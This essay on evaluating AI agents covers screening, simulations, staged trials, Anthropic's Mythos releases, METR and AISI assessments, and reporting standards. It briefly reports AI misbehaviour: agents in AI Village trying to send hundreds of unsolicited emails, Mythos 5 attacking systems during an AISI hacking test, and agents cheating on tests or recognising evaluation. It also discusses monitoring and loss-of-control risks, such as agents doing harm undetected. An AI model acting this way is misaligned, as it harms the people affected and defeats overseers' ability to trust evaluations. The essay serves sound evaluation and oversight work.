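A cheap screen will often eliminate the best agent. A screen with a validity of 0.3 eliminates the best of five agents roughly 45% of the time if it keeps two, and about a quarter of the time if it keeps three. The loss is smaller than this sounds, because one of the remaining agents is often nearly as good.

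A screen that is unfair to a whole type of agent is a more serious problem. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests, which allowed one attempt at short coding problems, missed the model's improvement on longer ones. Qodo then built a new test for longer work. A company that rejected the model after the first test would not have discovered the improvement.

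Before excluding an agent, an evaluator should read some of its failed runs. Anthropic says that if a leading model fails all of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. The evaluator can also send one randomly chosen rejected agent to the next stage. If such agents keep doing well there, the screen is a poor predictor of later performance.

The simulation should contain what the screening tasks left out, such as customers who object, contradictory records and requests the agent should refuse. It should also include cases where the agent should act. While testing web searches, Anthropic found that a test with only one kind of case can lead developers to build an agent that searches for almost everything. An agent is ready for live trials when it succeeds often enough and the logs show no mistakes the shop could not undo.

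Live trials need much closer supervision and, as in the App Store trial, dry runs first. Kapoor and colleagues mention that agents in AI Village, a project where several agents pursue open-ended goals together, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. A shop could start with ten or twenty real requests, have an employee approve every refund, and use a second agent to watch for unexpected actions.

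If these trials go well, the shop can give the agent a small share of its requests and have staff review a random sample each week. It should decide in advance what would make it stop using the agent, such as one refund to the wrong account or a success rate below that of its own staff. If the shop changes the model or scaffold, it should send the agent back at least to the simulation. It still needs other tests after release, because monitoring finds problems only after they have reached customers. According to Anthropic, customer complaints also tend to be about severe problems and rarely explain the cause.

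Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in stages too. It feared that an early version might damage internal systems, so it tested the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely in February 2026. The company had not done this before. Later tests showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive work. A day of testing is too short to rule out rare misbehaviour, but it can reveal frequent problems before thousands of people depend on the model.

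Anthropic compares combining evaluation methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. The methods won't cover each other's gaps if the screening tasks, the simulation and the weekly review all use the same AI grader, because any problem the grader misses will go undetected in all three.

### What Anthropic, METR and AISI did in 2026

Developers have had to rely more on judgement because their best models now pass many of the tests that a program can grade. Anthropic said in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of its most concrete, objectively scored tests. The remaining evidence came from performance trends, which Anthropic called "highly noisy and backward-looking", and subjective reports from staff who used the model. Anthropic also said it found oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model.

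The company had already changed its safety policy in February. Under the old policy, it asked whether a particular test could "rule out" or "rule in" a given level of danger. The new policy still has thresholds but puts more emphasis on an overall judgement of the risk. An overall judgement is more honest when no single test can determine the level of danger, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

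Mythos 5.1 illustrates the difficulty of dividing an evaluation budget. Anthropic had set 0.80 as a notable score on two long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. It also scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions where experts average 0.22. Anthropic calls such automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for its decision. To judge whether the model could replace the few specialists a weapons project would need, Anthropic also had experts work with it and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third rated it 0.

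Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace such specialists because it had few new ideas and made mistakes that took expertise to catch. These observations are useful, and a score would not include them. But the experts disagreed so widely that the result could depend on which ones the company happened to ask.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that these decisions rest on "vibes", although he thinks most of them turn out well. He wants Anthropic to say what biology test results would have led to the opposite decision. This is a fair request and would take very little effort to meet. If evaluators state their threshold before seeing the results, others can tell if they change it afterwards.

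METR's work has changed in a similar way. It estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR said it would need more hard tasks to find that limit by testing alone.

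When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and scores on 212 benchmarks. It added a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. This approach gives METR far more evidence than it could produce itself, but METR has to trust that the figures are accurate and complete.

METR also fits its tests to particular questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It used only five tasks of its own. It said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with its own policy or how well the model behaved, so the result is not a general approval of the model.

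Some of METR's assessments examine companies instead of single models. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from agents that the companies use internally. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that such assessments cover three questions: what incidents have occurred and whether training may have hidden worse ones, whether an agent could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up research. Benchmarks can help with the last question, but the first two require access to a company's records and monitoring systems.

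AISI runs its own tests of both ability and behaviour, such as its hacking tests and its studies of evaluation awareness. Three of its researchers also co-wrote Kapoor and colleagues' paper on open-world evaluation. Mythos 5's attacks during one of AISI's hacking tests show why an evaluator who gives an agent internet access to make a test more realistic also has to pay for someone to watch it.

### What a report has to disclose

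Readers can judge a conclusion only if they know how the evaluator reached it. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a report identify the kind of work it is about, the setting of the test and the piece of work that was scored, and state the strongest claim the score supports. For SWE-bench, the strongest claim is that an agent, given a description of the fault and a copy of the project, can write a change that passes the benchmark's tests. The score doesn't show whether the agent can find out what a client wants, review a colleague's code or plan a release.

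METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions two reporting standards to which its staff contributed. STREAM covers what developers should share to show that their tests are rigorous, so far only for chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. For tests of agents on long and messy tasks, a report should include at least the following:

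- The decision that the test is meant to inform, and the result that would have changed it.
- The exact version of the model, its safeguards, scaffold, tools and spending limit. METR's published summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, appeared on 9 November but contains observations from 23 September, and METR (2026) explains that it tested an early version.
- Where the tasks came from, which ones the evaluator left out and why, and what the test environment simplifies.
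- The number of tasks, the number of runs on each, the margin of error, and whether the main figure is an average or the best result. Kapoor and colleagues also recommend giving the cost, so that readers can judge whether a larger budget would have led to a better result.
- How the evaluator graded the work, and how often experts agreed with the grades in a random sample.
- When, how and why people helped the agent.
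- How often the agent cheated and how the score treats those runs. If the agent recognised the test, the report should estimate how this changed its behaviour, which cheema found largely missing from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2.
- The logs, or an explanation of why they are secret.
- Who paid for the test, what access the evaluator had, and who could change or block the report.

Disclosing the conditions of an evaluation takes little effort and can change how much weight readers give to everything else in the report. METR discloses that it received no payment for its work on Mythos 5.2 and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose more in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They say that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part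 of it, that it removed nothing, and that they changed none of their conclusions. They also say that they worked only from Anthropic's own internal report, so readers know that the reviewers could catch weak reasoning in that report but not facts that Anthropic left out of it.
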